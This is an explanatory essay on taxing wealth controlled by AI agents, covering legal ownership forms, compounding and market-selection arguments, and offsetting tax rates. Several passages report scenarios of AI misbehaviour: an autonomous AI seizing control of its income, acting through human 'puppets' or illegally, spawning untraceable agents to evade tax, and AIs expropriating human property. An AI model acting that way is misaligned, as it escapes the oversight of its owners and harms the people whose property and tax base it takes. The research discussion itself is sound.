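# Taxing the wealth of AI agents to slow its compounding

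## What would it mean to tax wealth held by an AI?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a payment account or other programs. AI-held wealth means assets that an AI system decides how to use, whether their legal owner is the AI, a company or a person. A trading program with full authority over a fund holds wealth in this sense, although the fund's investors own every share. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to tax such wealth or the income from it. The subject attracts interest partly because an agent with no living costs might accumulate wealth faster than any person does.

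Wealth compounds when its owner reinvests the returns, which then earn returns of their own. Suppose two owners each start with $1 million and earn 5 percent a year after inflation. The first reinvests everything. The second lives on three-fifths of the return and reinvests the rest, so the second fortune grows by 2 percent a year. After 50 years, the first owner has about $11.5 million and the second about $2.7 million. After 100 years, they have about $131.5 million and $7.2 million.

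Both owners earned the same rate of return. They differ only in their reinvestment rate, the share of the return they add to their wealth, which is 100 percent for the first owner and 40 percent for the second. The gap between their yearly growth rates, here 3 percentage points, is the first owner's growth advantage. An expansionist agent is one whose aims can always use more resources, so it behaves like the first owner and reinvests nearly all it earns.

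### What a tax can fall on

A wealth tax is a yearly tax on the value of what someone owns, minus their debts. At 2 percent, each owner in the example pays $20,000 in the first year. A capital income tax is a tax on the return from wealth, such as profit, interest or dividends. At 40 percent, it also takes $20,000 from the $50,000 return. A consumption tax, such as value added tax, is a tax on spending. The second owner pays it on $30,000 of living costs, but the first owner pays nothing as long as they buy only assets.

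A tax can be flat, taking the same share from everyone, or progressive, taking a larger share from larger fortunes or incomes. Suppose a country charges 2 percent only on wealth above $50 million. An owner of $60 million pays $200,000, or about 0.3 percent of the whole fortune. An owner of $1 billion pays $19 million, or 1.9 percent.

The choice between flat and progressive rates matters a good deal for compounding. If both owners in the example keep spending the same share of their wealth, a flat 2 percent wealth tax cuts the first owner's growth from 5 percent to 3 and the second owner's from 2 percent to zero, so the gap stays at 3 points. The progressive version takes nothing from either owner until the first passes $50 million, after about 80 years, and from then on it slows only that owner. Owners often pay less than the statutory rate because of deductions, avoidance and evasion. The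 effective rate is the tax they actually pay as a share of the true base.

### Who would owe it

The legal owner of an asset owes the tax on it, whoever makes the investment decisions. Different parties may therefore owe the tax on the same investments made by the same AI, depending on who owns the assets.

In the simplest arrangement, people own a firm and an AI makes its decisions. The firm pays tax on its profit, and the shareholders pay tax on their dividends and on their gains when they sell. In a country with a personal wealth tax, they also pay tax on the value of their shares. This arrangement is possible today, within the limits of company law. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, points out that Delaware requires every company director to be human, and that the rule holds across American jurisdictions. An AI can make every decision in practice while a human board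 keeps the legal authority to overrule it. The owners can also end the compounding at any time by taking the profits out and spending them.

A company or trust might instead be the legal owner with no human directing it. The entity then owes any tax that applies to companies or trusts, but taxes on people do not apply, because no shareholder receives a dividend and no person holds shares that a wealth tax could count. Fagan, drawing on the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, describes how someone might create such an owner in the United States. A person forms a limited liability company (LLC), a company whose members write most of its rules, signs an operating agreement that binds it to do whatever a program specifies, and then withdraws. The Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model for state statutes, provides for dissolution after 90 days without members, but does not list that provision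 among those an operating agreement cannot change. New York's statute allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement sets.

Fagan is unsure whether such a company could lawfully outlast its grace period, so the memberless LLC is a statutory gap that somebody might exploit, not yet an established form. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, describes looser versions that take less legal ingenuity. For example, an agent may keep running after its creator dies or disappears, or a shell company may have an owner on paper but no assets a claimant could collect.

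The third possibility is that the AI itself is the legal owner. It would owe the tax in its own name, if legislators had made it a taxpayer. No AI is in this position today because, as Pearson notes, AI agents cannot legally hold assets. But they can control assets without having title to them. Whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can move the money in it, and Fagan considers an agent that pays its own running costs through an anonymous crypto wallet. A tax office could see that wallet's transactions but would have no owner to bill.

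### The law in late 2026

A legal person is anything that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Companies are legal persons, and the question for legislators is whether an AI should be one too. The European Parliament floated "electronic personhood" for robots in 2017, Pearson recounts, and more recently a handful of US states have introduced bills that explicitly bar AI from legal personhood. Such a bar would prevent an AI from being an owner or taxpayer, but it would not affect a firm that people own and an AI runs. Depending on its wording, it might not affect the memberless LLC either, because the company is the legal person in that case.

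Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has taken the opposite approach. In May 2026 he sent the Senate a draft law that would create a corporate category for AI-operated businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). He then argued for these "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times, according to The News International's *Argentina to become world's first country to introduce 'AI-Automated' company* (2026).

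News reports conflict on whether Argentina's bill would grant legal personality to AI itself. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early July that the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms* (Lopez, 2026) also reported that the draft needs a human in charge. In late September, when it was still a bill, the news agency EFE described it as granting legal personality to AI itself, in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), and cited experts who called it a leap into the void. These accounts would be consistent if the legal person is the company and the AI only manages it. Argentina would then be creating an ordinary corporate taxpayer with unusual management. Il Sole 24 Ore's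 *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall’AI con responsabilità limitata* (2026) also reports tax breaks for these companies, which would let them accumulate wealth faster.

### Three designs for finding the taxpayer

To tax an asset, a government has to connect it to somebody who must pay. This is hard with AI agents because they copy themselves, divide a task among short-lived copies and call on models from other companies, so no obvious line separates one agent from the next.

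*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes drawing that line with a new kind of company, the Algorithmic Corporation or A-corp. AIs run it, and humans own it and must disclose that they do. It holds property, makes contracts and goes to court in its own name. When an owner sets one up, a managing AI receives a private key, a secret code for signing digitally, and the law treats an act as the company's only if it carries that signature. The manager can give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. A public registry stores the matching public keys, so a bank or supplier can check within moments whether an agent is authorized to act. All the copies of a model that work for the company draw on the same assets, so nobody has to settle whether seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen.

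Arbel and colleagues expect these companies to sort agents by their goals. A manager that gives broad permissions to an agent with different goals risks losing the assets, so managers have reason to share control only with agents whose goals match their own. Companies that share control with the wrong agents would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough owners would register voluntarily, so they want the law eventually to require agents to present A-corp credentials and businesses to check them.

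They consider the objection that successful A-corps would put much of the economy in AI hands. They answer that governments could tax the assets and redistribute the proceeds, and that taxes may distort the behaviour of AIs less than that of people, since an AI may not have leisure as an alternative to work. They do not say how high the tax would have to be. They also argue that lawful property gives agents a reason to obey the law, an effect that a heavy tax might weaken.

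A progressive tax would strain the A-corp design in a way that liability law does not, by giving agents a strong reason to split their assets among many A-corps. Arbel and colleagues think agents will not split their assets this way, because each A-corp costs money to register and capitalise and because splitting up hampers operations. But if the tax started at $50 million, an agent could avoid it on a billion dollars by using 25 companies of $40 million each, unless the tax office added the companies together under their human owner. The disclosure rule lets the tax office do this, as long as the register names the real owner. A more basic difficulty, which Pearson raises, is that an A-corp requires an identifiable human owner and some agents will have none.

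Suppose nobody knows who owns a program that sells tax-filing services. Its income goes untaxed, it can undercut competitors that pay tax, and other owners gain a reason to lose track of their programs on purpose. Fagan would assign every such program an owner using two old doctrines of property law. Accession gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is prominently connected to, as a calf goes to the owner of the cow. A creator would therefore own any agent that investigators can trace back to that creator, along with any agents it spawns, and would pay tax on the income they all earn. First possession gives an unowned thing, such as a wild animal, to whoever takes control of it first. An untraceable agent on a public cloud service would therefore belong to the first party to decrypt it and take custody. An untraceable agent on a firm's own closed server would belong to the firm, again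 by accession. Where capture would cost more than the agent is worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty.

Fagan considers making the AI itself the taxpayer and finds that it would not solve the problem. An AI with legal personality could spawn untraceable agents, let them earn the income and collect it in secret, as a human tax evader would.

It is hard to judge how well first possession would work against large hidden fortunes. Hunters would have most to gain from the richest agents, but those agents could also pay for the best concealment. A hunter has to find the code and break the encryption before owning anything. Fagan acknowledges that current law against breaking into computer accounts would have to change first, and gives no estimate of how often captures would succeed.

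In *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025) propose making an autonomous AI a taxpayer, separate from the company that owns it. They call an AI autonomous if neither its programmers nor its corporate owner can dictate, replicate or predict what it will do. The owner would be fully liable for the AI's acts unless the owner placed it in a shell company with no other assets, which gives the owner a reason to separate the AI's income from its own. The tax would fall on the AI's income, and the countries where its users live would collect it, because the programmers and servers could be anywhere. The rate would rise with a harm index, which might record how often a model generates false statements or how much copyrighted work it uses. The owner would calculate the index and the US tax authority would audit it.

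Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, gave a simpler version in an interview with Michigan Law. The AI gets a bank account and an instruction to maximise the balance by all lawful means. It is taxed more if it gets a worse score for harm, so it keeps more money by doing less harm. Avi-Yonah worries most about who would set the scores.

Under the proposal, an agent that harms nobody and reinvests everything pays the lowest rate and grows the fastest, which is odd for a tax meant to slow accumulation. An agent instructed to maximise its bank balance also nearly fits the definition of an expansionist agent. Legislators could count the size of a fortune as a harm in itself, but the scheme would then amount to a progressive tax.

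Other scholars see no need for a new legal person. Christina Dimitropoulou, whom Avi-Yonah and colleagues cite, argues that personhood for tax purposes alone would cost more in administration than it gained. In *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) propose giving each agent above a certain size an "activity passport" that records its registered owner, jurisdiction, output, and use of energy and computing power. The legal beneficiary would then be billed for the tax. This fits existing tax law well, but it has the same weakness as the A-corp, because it needs someone to register.

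### What the tax is for

Avi-Yonah and colleagues distinguish three goals of taxation: raising revenue, redistributing wealth and regulating private behaviour. Slowing the growth of AI-held wealth, the purpose considered here, is a form of regulation, and a tax can raise revenue or reduce inequality without achieving it. If an AI earns 5 percent a year on its wealth and reinvests what remains after a 1 percent wealth tax, its wealth still grows by about 4 percent a year, and so does the tax revenue. Giving that revenue to people who own little reduces hardship and some inequality, but the AI-held share of all wealth may keep rising. A tax meant to slow growth succeeds only if it narrows the gap between the growth rates of AI-held wealth and other wealth, and it could do that while raising very little money.

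## Why would agents that reinvest everything outgrow the rest?

The argument that AI-held wealth will crowd out other wealth rests on selection. An owner's wealth grows each year at their rate of return times the fraction of returns they reinvest. If owners keep differing in how much they reinvest and earn, the one whose wealth grows fastest holds a larger share of the total every year, and that share approaches 100 percent. This can happen even if nearly all people and nearly all AI agents spend freely.

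If an owner earns an annual return r and reinvests a share s of it, their fortune multiplies by (1 + sr)^t over t years. When two owners earn the same positive return but reinvest different shares, s₁ and s₂, the ratio of the first fortune to the second is multiplied by (1 + s₁r)/(1 + s₂r) every year. If s₁ is larger, this factor is above one and the ratio grows without limit. An owner who reinvests more but starts with less will therefore still become the richer of the two, though a smaller starting fortune makes this take longer.

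Suppose an expansionist agent starts with 1 percent of all wealth and reinvests everything it earns, while everyone else reinvests half. Both earn 5 percent a year. After 50 years, each dollar the agent started with has grown to $11.47, compared with $3.44 for everyone else, and the agent holds 3.3 percent of all wealth. At higher returns, its share grows much faster.

| Return | Agent's growth | Everyone else's growth | Agent's share after 50 years | Years until the agent holds half |
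|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 191 |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 9.4% | 99 |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 44% | 53 |
| 30% | 30% | 15% | 82% | 37 |

At these reinvestment rates the growth advantage is half the return, so a wealth tax meant to cancel it would have to rise with the return. At a 5 percent return the process takes centuries, so the argument is urgent only if AI raises returns well above that. The argument also doesn't cover how such agents would fare against each other. If they all reinvest everything and earn the same return, their joint share of wealth approaches 100 percent, but none gains on the others.

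The formula leaves out wages. Someone with $100,000 who saves the $5,000 return and $10,000 of salary increases their wealth by 15 percent in a year, three times as fast as an agent that earns the same rate of return and has no other income to reinvest.

### Why patient investors do not already own the world

No family or trust has come to own most of the world, though the argument implies that one should have by saving everything for centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to explain this in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014). He starts from a model in which whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce tomorrow. Patient owners' share grows until they hold nearly everything, after which the distribution hardly changes. Christiano calls this model naive and says it plainly does not describe the present world. He argues that it fails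 because people have been the most important resource, and no investor can own the next generation of people.

Most income is wages, so someone who owns 1 percent of the world's capital collects only about 0.3 percent of the world's income from it. If machines did all the work, the income now paid as wages would go to the machines' owners, and the same person would collect about 1 percent of all income.

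Owners also die, and their heirs and managers want somewhat different things, so a fortune drifts away from its founder's aims. Christiano expects that owners could eventually design an AI manager with exactly their aims and keep it, or copies of it, running indefinitely. Values also drift across the wider population because parents only loosely influence what their children value, but the makers of AI systems could probably, in time, set each new system's values directly.

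Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes too. Christiano thinks this check might weaken if AIs gained political representation. AIs that shared an owner's values would vote in proportion to their numbers, so there would be no particular reason to expect redistribution to work against those values. This is the most speculative step in the essay, since no country lets an AI vote and some US states are considering laws against AI personhood. Christiano finds the whole argument plausible but "very far from certain".

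### Complements and substitutes

Accumulation has also tended to limit itself, because an extra machine is worth less when there are too few people to operate it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI would remove this limit. The economist Thomas Piketty had claimed that, without strong redistribution, wealth concentrates from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think this claim will probably hold in the future, though they think it was wrong about the past.

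Their reason is that capital and labor have so far been complements, meaning that production needs both and a surplus of either lowers its price. Suppose output equals 2KL/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labor, and each unit of capital or labor earns what the last unit of its kind adds to output. With one unit of each, output is 1, and capital and labor earn 0.5 each. If savers triple the capital while labor stays the same, output rises only to 1.5. The return on each unit of capital falls from 0.5 to 0.125, so capital's total earnings fall from 0.5 to 0.375, while wages rise from 0.5 to 1.125.

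Capital and labor are substitutes if machines can do whatever workers do. In the extreme case, output is capital plus labor, K + L. Tripling the capital then leaves the return on each unit unchanged, so the income of its owners triples.

The evidence that capital and labor have been complements is fairly strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. They add that inventors mostly design technology to save labor, which suggests that labor is the scarce input. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent.

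Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work, but production would no longer require them. Robots would stay useful as they multiplied, so returns would not fall as owners accumulated more, and capital's share of income would approach 100 percent. Inequality would still settle at some high level if everyone saved the same share, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks. But Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save a larger share and earn higher returns. They cite Piketty's finding that larger American university endowments earned higher returns. They also cite the growth of private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into and whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now.

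They conclude that the owners who "inherit the earth" will be those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can commit to keep doing so. They are writing mainly about wealthy families and trusts, but an expansionist agent would fit the description well, apart from the starting fortune. They also note that AIs may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that AIs would probably end up owning the capital themselves, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AIs would know sooner than people which kinds were worth buying.

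### How much risk to take

According to Trammell and Patel, the right amount of risk is roughly that given by the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake on a favorable gamble. The rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which in repeated gambles means maximizing the long-run growth rate.

Suppose an investor can bet repeatedly on a coin that comes up in their favor 60 percent of the time, and a win pays as much as the stake. Under the Kelly rule they stake 20 percent of their wealth each time, and their fortune typically grows by about 2 percent per bet. Staking half gives a higher average, with expected wealth growing by 10 percent per bet, but that average comes from a few very large winners. The typical fortune shrinks by about 3 percent per bet, since it takes a gain of 100 percent to make up for a loss of 50 percent. Staking everything gives the highest average of all,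 but leaves only a 0.6 percent chance of having any money after ten bets.

Trammell and Patel report that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment opportunities, those who invest in a roughly Kelly-like way will almost certainly own nearly everything in the long run.

Selection favors agents that reinvest all their returns and are also fairly careful with them. An agent that valued its billionth dollar as much as its first would stake everything on any gamble with good odds, and would soon be broke.

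### What economists have proved about market selection

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley give a more rigorous version of the argument in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). They studied economies with complete markets, in which traders can insure against any possible future event by buying a claim on it. They proved that a trader's long-run survival in such economies depends only on how patient the trader is and how accurate the trader's beliefs are.

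For the simplest case, where chance events in each period are independent of earlier ones, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine these two traits in a survival index:

survival index = log β − I

Here β is the discount factor, the value a trader puts on consumption next period relative to consumption now, so a patient trader's β is close to 1. I is the relative entropy, which measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities and is zero when the beliefs are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning their consumption tends to zero. Attitudes to risk do not affect which traders vanish.

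For example, suppose two events are equally likely. A trader with correct beliefs and a β of 0.98 has an index of −0.0202. A more patient trader, with a β of 0.99, believes the first event has a 55 percent chance. The second trader's index is higher, at −0.0151, so its patience makes up for its error and it takes over the market. If the second trader put the chance at 60 percent, its index would be −0.0305, and the accurate trader would win instead.

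Blume and Easley also describe a result about traders who follow fixed rules, which is closer to the selection argument about AI. If one trader saves at the highest rate in the market and divides those savings among assets according to the true probabilities, that trader eventually controls all the wealth. Dividing savings this way is the Kelly rule applied to a market. The traders in most of these models live forever, which fits an AI better than a person.

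*Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010), a survey, describes limits to the theorems. Markets can fail to select for accurate beliefs when markets are incomplete, when consumption grows too fast, or when patience and accuracy are correlated across traders. In an incomplete market, traders who are too optimistic may bid up asset prices until better-informed traders choose to consume more now and save less. The better-informed traders' share of wealth then shrinks until they vanish from the market. An agent committed to reinvesting everything would not make that choice, but the survey also reports an example in which a patient trader with correct beliefs still disappears.

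Fast growth would help an expansionist agent. In a growing economy, the survival index gains an extra term, equal to the growth rate times a number that is higher for traders who tire more slowly of additional consumption. Such a trader can therefore overtake one who is more accurate or more patient.

### An AI economy beside a human one

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe how this process might work across a whole economy. In their model, output requires physical capital, such as factories, robots and computers, and cognitive work, which people or AI can supply. AI software can spread quickly onto any available hardware, so once AI can do every essential task, hardware becomes the bottleneck and nearly all income goes to its owners.

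Growiec and colleagues first assume that the owners are human, then consider a case in which an autonomous AI controls the income from its own services. Companies might hand over this control under competitive pressure, or the AI might take it. The AI might have legal personhood, act through human "puppets" or operate illegally. It buys its own machines, so people and AI both accumulate capital in what Growiec and colleagues call a dual economy. Human cognitive work becomes tiny relative to AI's, so the human economy barely grows while the AI economy grows rapidly, and the AI's share of all physical capital approaches 100%. Inequality among people might rise at first and then fall back, because the largest gains go to the AI.

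Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave saving behavior and market structure out of the model, so they raise the dual economy as a possibility without deriving it from how much each side saves. It also depends on people keeping their capital in the slow economy. A pension fund could instead buy data centers, rent them to AIs, and earn the AI economy's return. Its share of all capital would then shrink only if the pensioners spent a larger fraction of that return than the AIs did, so the outcome would again depend on how much each side reinvests.

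The scenario also requires AI to respect human property. Growiec and colleagues warn that two economies on one planet might come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, and that a capable AI could then take what people own.

### Would returns stay high?

If returns fell for everyone, selection would slow but not reverse. If the return in the earlier example dropped to 1 percent, the agent would still gain on everyone else, but it would need more than 900 years to reach half of all wealth.

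Returns might fall even after full automation. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources, which earn about 5 percent of income today, to earn nearly all of it if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world. Building more machines would then add little, and an agent could keep growing only by acquiring land and minerals. Trammell also thinks new goods might slow the acceleration of growth for a time, though probably not permanently. Wear and obsolescence also reduce the return that an agent can add to its wealth. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics chips that run AI lose about 30 percent of their value a year.

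A single owner might also run short of good investments before others do, but the endowment figures suggest that size has so far been an advantage, at least for universities. *If all invested dollars are managed by agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI-run conglomerate would never become too large to manage well, because the AI could always make more copies of itself. The essay offers no data or formal model to support this, and the claim is hard to assess because even identical copies would have to coordinate.

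### Losses and squandered fortunes

In a June 2026 episode of his podcast, Patel discussed these questions with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas. Trammell pointed out that some people already seem never to have enough wealth. They have not taken over the economy because of what he called dissipation shocks. For example, they leave their money to children who squander it or to a foundation that spends it.

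Patel offered another reason why the Rockefellers' descendants do not own everything. A century ago there were no index funds, so a family could not easily invest in the whole economy. A small fraction of the businesses of that time account for most of the value today, and a family that missed them fell behind even if it was thrifty. Patel worries that investing in the whole economy is becoming difficult again as more of the gains go to private companies. Trammell is less worried, because private companies still make up well under 20 percent of the US market by value, excluding very small firms.

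An AI agent has no children, but it can lose wealth in other ways. Thieves might steal its keys, a court might freeze its accounts, or its developer might shut it down or retrain it to pursue other goals. Whether such losses cancel the agent's advantage depends on how large and frequent they are. In the example with a 5 percent return, the advantage disappears if the agent loses half its wealth about every 29 years while others lose nothing. At a 20 percent return, it would have to lose half about every 8 years.

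Christiano thinks random losses change little. If they destroy wealth evenly, everyone grows more slowly and shares stay the same. If they pass wealth to lucky bystanders, then in an economy of machines a large owner would also own a proportionate share of the bystanders. This argument holds for losses that fall on all owners alike, but not for losses that fall mainly on AI agents, such as seizures by a hostile government.

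Trammell and Patel add that a squandered fortune would be much harder to rebuild after full automation, because nobody could earn it back by working. This applies to both AI agents and people, but it favors whichever makes fewer mistakes.

### Agents that have had enough

Imas doubts that many owners want unlimited wealth. He said on the podcast that people usually tire of additional goods and turn to status, and that the great industrialists ended up building libraries. If the rich had enough of what capital can buy, the return on capital would fall, and they would consume more and invest less.

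Patel replied that a few exceptions are enough, because their part of the economy grows faster than the rest. Imas agreed that the story would be right for anyone who valued accumulation for its own sake, and had no answer to the point about exceptions. Trammell mentioned people who might keep accumulating for a further purpose, such as those seeking religious or political influence and philanthropists who hope to create as many happy beings as possible.

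An AI agent with bounded aims would stop accumulating wealth at some point, and developers could try to build only agents of that kind. The selection argument implies that even one agent without such bounds would eventually outgrow the rest, but this may take a long time if it starts small. If it began with one millionth of all wealth and everyone else reinvested half of their returns, it would need about 570 years to reach half of all wealth at a 5 percent return, and about 160 years at 20 percent.

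Agents that reinvest everything might not outgrow the rest. Patel noted that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share, but prefers to let his wealth compound while the company builds data centers. An expansionist agent would have little growth advantage over such an owner. High returns also make it easier for people to keep up while still spending. Someone with $1 million who spends $50,000 a year uses up the entire return at 5 percent, but only a quarter of it at 20 percent.

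People might also save more because they expect AI to replace their labor. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect this to happen to all human labor at some uncertain date. Each household will then receive control of AI labor according to its wealth, so they all compete to save more beforehand. This competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without it. No household gets ahead, because the others save more too.

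If people behaved like this, they would enter the age of AI with a higher reinvestment rate than the example assumes. However, Maresca's households compete for a one-time prize, and that competition ends when AI arrives. The selection argument depends on what people do in the decades afterward. Most people own too little to live on the returns, so without wages or transfers they would have to spend down what they have.

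### Mowshowitz's objections

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Trammell and Patel's conclusion is "basic math" given their premises, but he rejects the scenario they describe. He lists several premises that they leave unstated. Humans must remain the main owners of capital and be able to make sensible decisions about it, although AIs far outmatch them. Courts and governments must also keep respecting private property indefinitely and at any scale, even when a claim covers an entire galaxy.

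Mowshowitz expects the first of these to fail. He argues that the best returns would go to AIs instructed to seek them, so if AIs may own capital, they will end up with all of it. This counts against the idea that rich families will own everything, and it supports the selection argument as applied to AI. But it leaves out the role of an AI's owners. If a client withdraws the profits an AI earns, the AI gains nothing, and the compounding lasts only as long as the client wants it to.

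His doubts about property are more damaging. He thinks AIs might at some point agree to expropriate people while respecting each other's property, as other groups have done to wealthy but powerless minorities. Trammell and Patel could fairly reply that this leaves their reasoning intact, because they present their essay as exploring what follows if Piketty's model comes to fit the world. But the objection still limits where their reasoning applies, since compounding determines who owns what only while somebody enforces ownership. A tax on AI-held wealth depends on the same enforcement.

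## How high must a tax be to cancel a growth advantage?

The offsetting rate is the tax rate at which a growth advantage falls to zero. It depends on how much each owner earns and reinvests, who pays the tax, and what happens to the revenue. The formulas below are simple arithmetic, not published estimates, and the returns in the examples are illustrative. The formulas assume that the government can collect the tax and that the tax doesn't lower anyone's pre-tax return or change the share they reinvest.

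### Growth after tax

Suppose an owner earns a return r on their wealth and pays a capital income tax at rate t, so that (1 − t)r remains. They reinvest a share s of this and spend the rest. A wealth tax at rate w then comes out of the wealth itself. The owner's wealth grows at the rate

g = s(1 − t)r − w

For example, an owner might earn 6 percent a year on their wealth, pay a 20 percent capital income tax, reinvest half of what remains and pay a 1 percent wealth tax. The income tax leaves 4.8 percent and the owner reinvests 2.4 percent, so their fortune grows by 1.4 percent a year after the wealth tax.

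This formula assumes that returns arrive and taxes fall due continuously instead of once a year. A fortune growing at rate g then multiplies by e^(gn) over n years, where e is about 2.718. This makes little difference at low rates, but a continuous rate of 30 percent comes to 35 percent a year. Fortunes in the high-return examples therefore grow faster than they would with yearly compounding.

Let s_A and r_A be the agent's reinvestment rate and return, and s_H and r_H those of everyone else. Without taxes, the agent's growth advantage is

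D = s_A·r_A − s_H·r_H

The ratio of the agent's wealth to everyone else's grows at rate D. If the agent starts with 1 percent of all wealth and D is 15 percentage points a year, it holds half of all wealth after about 31 years.

### Taxing everyone or only the agent

A flat wealth tax on everyone lowers the agent's growth rate and everyone else's equally, so the gap stays at D if the government spends the revenue on current services. With an advantage of 15 percentage points, the agent still reaches half of all wealth after 31 years, although total wealth is lower.

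A flat capital income tax does better, because it takes more growth from whoever earns and reinvests more. It shrinks the growth gap from D to (1 − t)D, where t is the tax rate. At 40 percent, it cuts an advantage of 15 points to 9, and the agent needs 51 years to reach half. But the gap closes completely only at 100 percent, when nobody's wealth grows.

If the agent alone pays, the offsetting wealth tax is equal to the advantage:

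w = D

The offsetting capital income tax is the rate that brings the agent's growth down to everyone else's:

t = 1 − (s_H·r_H)/(s_A·r_A)

The table gives both rates for an agent that reinvests everything while everyone else reinvests half.

| Agent's return | Others' return | Agent's growth | Others' growth | Offsetting wealth tax | Offsetting capital income tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 50% |
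| 30% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| 30% | 6% | 30% | 3% | 27% | 90% |

When everyone earns the same return, the income tax rate that offsets the agent's growth advantage depends only on the reinvestment rates. A legislature could set it at 50 percent without knowing whether AI would raise returns to 6 percent or 30 percent, but the offsetting wealth tax would have to be five times as high at 30 percent as at 6 percent. If the agent also earns a higher return than other owners, the offsetting rates for both taxes rise steeply.

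However, an income tax cannot always cancel an agent's growth advantage. Suppose people have lost their wages and live on their savings, earning 6 percent and spending 8 percent of their wealth each year, so their wealth shrinks by 2 percent a year. Even a 100 percent tax on the agent's income would only hold its wealth constant, so its share of total wealth would keep rising. If the agent also earned 6 percent, an 8 percent wealth tax would make its wealth shrink at the same rate as people's. If people could save from wages, the tax rate needed would be lower.

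A government could also force the agent to spend. Trammell and Patel suggest extending to individuals a rule like the one that requires American foundations to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year. They note that if the government confiscates whatever an owner fails to spend, the rule amounts to a 100 percent tax on saving above some threshold. For an agent that would otherwise spend nothing, a minimum of 5 percent of wealth slows growth as much as a 5 percent wealth tax. Trammell and Patel expect returns after full automation to be many times higher than 5 percent, which would make the present minimum nearly meaningless.

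### Converting one tax into the other

When all wealth earns the same return, a wealth tax and a capital income tax can raise the same amount. *Taxing Wealth and Capital Income When Returns are Heterogeneous* (Guvenen, Kambourov and colleagues, 2023) shows that the equivalent wealth tax rate is the return times the income tax rate. A 3 percent wealth tax is equivalent to a 50 percent income tax when the return is 6 percent, but to only a 10 percent income tax when the return is 30 percent. If AI raises returns, a wealth tax at a fixed rate will take a smaller share of the income from wealth.

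Equivalent taxes have different effects on the gap because the growth formula assumes that people respond to an income tax by cutting both their spending and their saving, but pay a wealth tax entirely out of their wealth. If they treated the wealth tax as a loss of income too, their growth rate would be s[(1 − t)r − w], and a flat wealth tax would narrow the gap by (s_A − s_H)w. With reinvestment rates of 100 and 50 percent, a 3 percent tax would then halve the gap at a 6 percent return, from 3 percentage points to 1.5. At a 30 percent return, it would only cut the gap from 15 points to 13.5, so under either assumption a flat wealth tax does little to narrow the gap with a fast-growing agent.

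Capital income taxes and wealth taxes also affect people differently when their returns differ. *Use It or Lose It* (Guvenen, Kambourov and colleagues, 2023) points out that more productive entrepreneurs pay more under a capital income tax, while people with similar wealth pay similar amounts under a wealth tax, however productive they are. The paper finds large efficiency gains from replacing the capital income tax with a wealth tax.

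One drawback of using a flat wealth tax to slow an AI agent is that it takes no larger share from whoever earns the highest return. If an agent earns 30 percent a year on its wealth and everyone else earns 6 percent, a flat 10 percent income tax takes 3 percent of the agent's wealth each year and 0.6 percent of everyone else's. A flat wealth tax takes the same percentage from both. The efficiency argument for a wealth tax may still be right, but it is an argument for leaving capital with the owner whose wealth grows fastest.

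### Spending the revenue or saving it

The results so far assume that the government spends the revenue. If other people receive it and add it to their wealth, the tax speeds up their growth as well as slowing the agent's.

Let x be the agent's share of all wealth. The agent pays a wealth tax at rate w, and everyone else receives and saves the revenue. The agent's growth rate falls by w. Everyone else's rises by w·x/(1 − x), because the payments are w·x of all wealth and the recipients own 1 − x of it. The gap between the growth rates becomes

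D − w − w·x/(1 − x) = D − w/(1 − x)

This reaches zero when

x = 1 − w/D

With a 3 percent tax and a growth advantage of 15 points, the agent's share of total wealth settles at 80 percent. Suppose the agent's wealth grows at 30 percent before tax and everyone else's at 15 percent. The tax lowers the agent's growth to 27 percent. At an 80 percent share, the agent has four times as much wealth as everyone else combined, so receiving the tax revenue adds 12 points to the others' growth, which brings it to 27 percent too.

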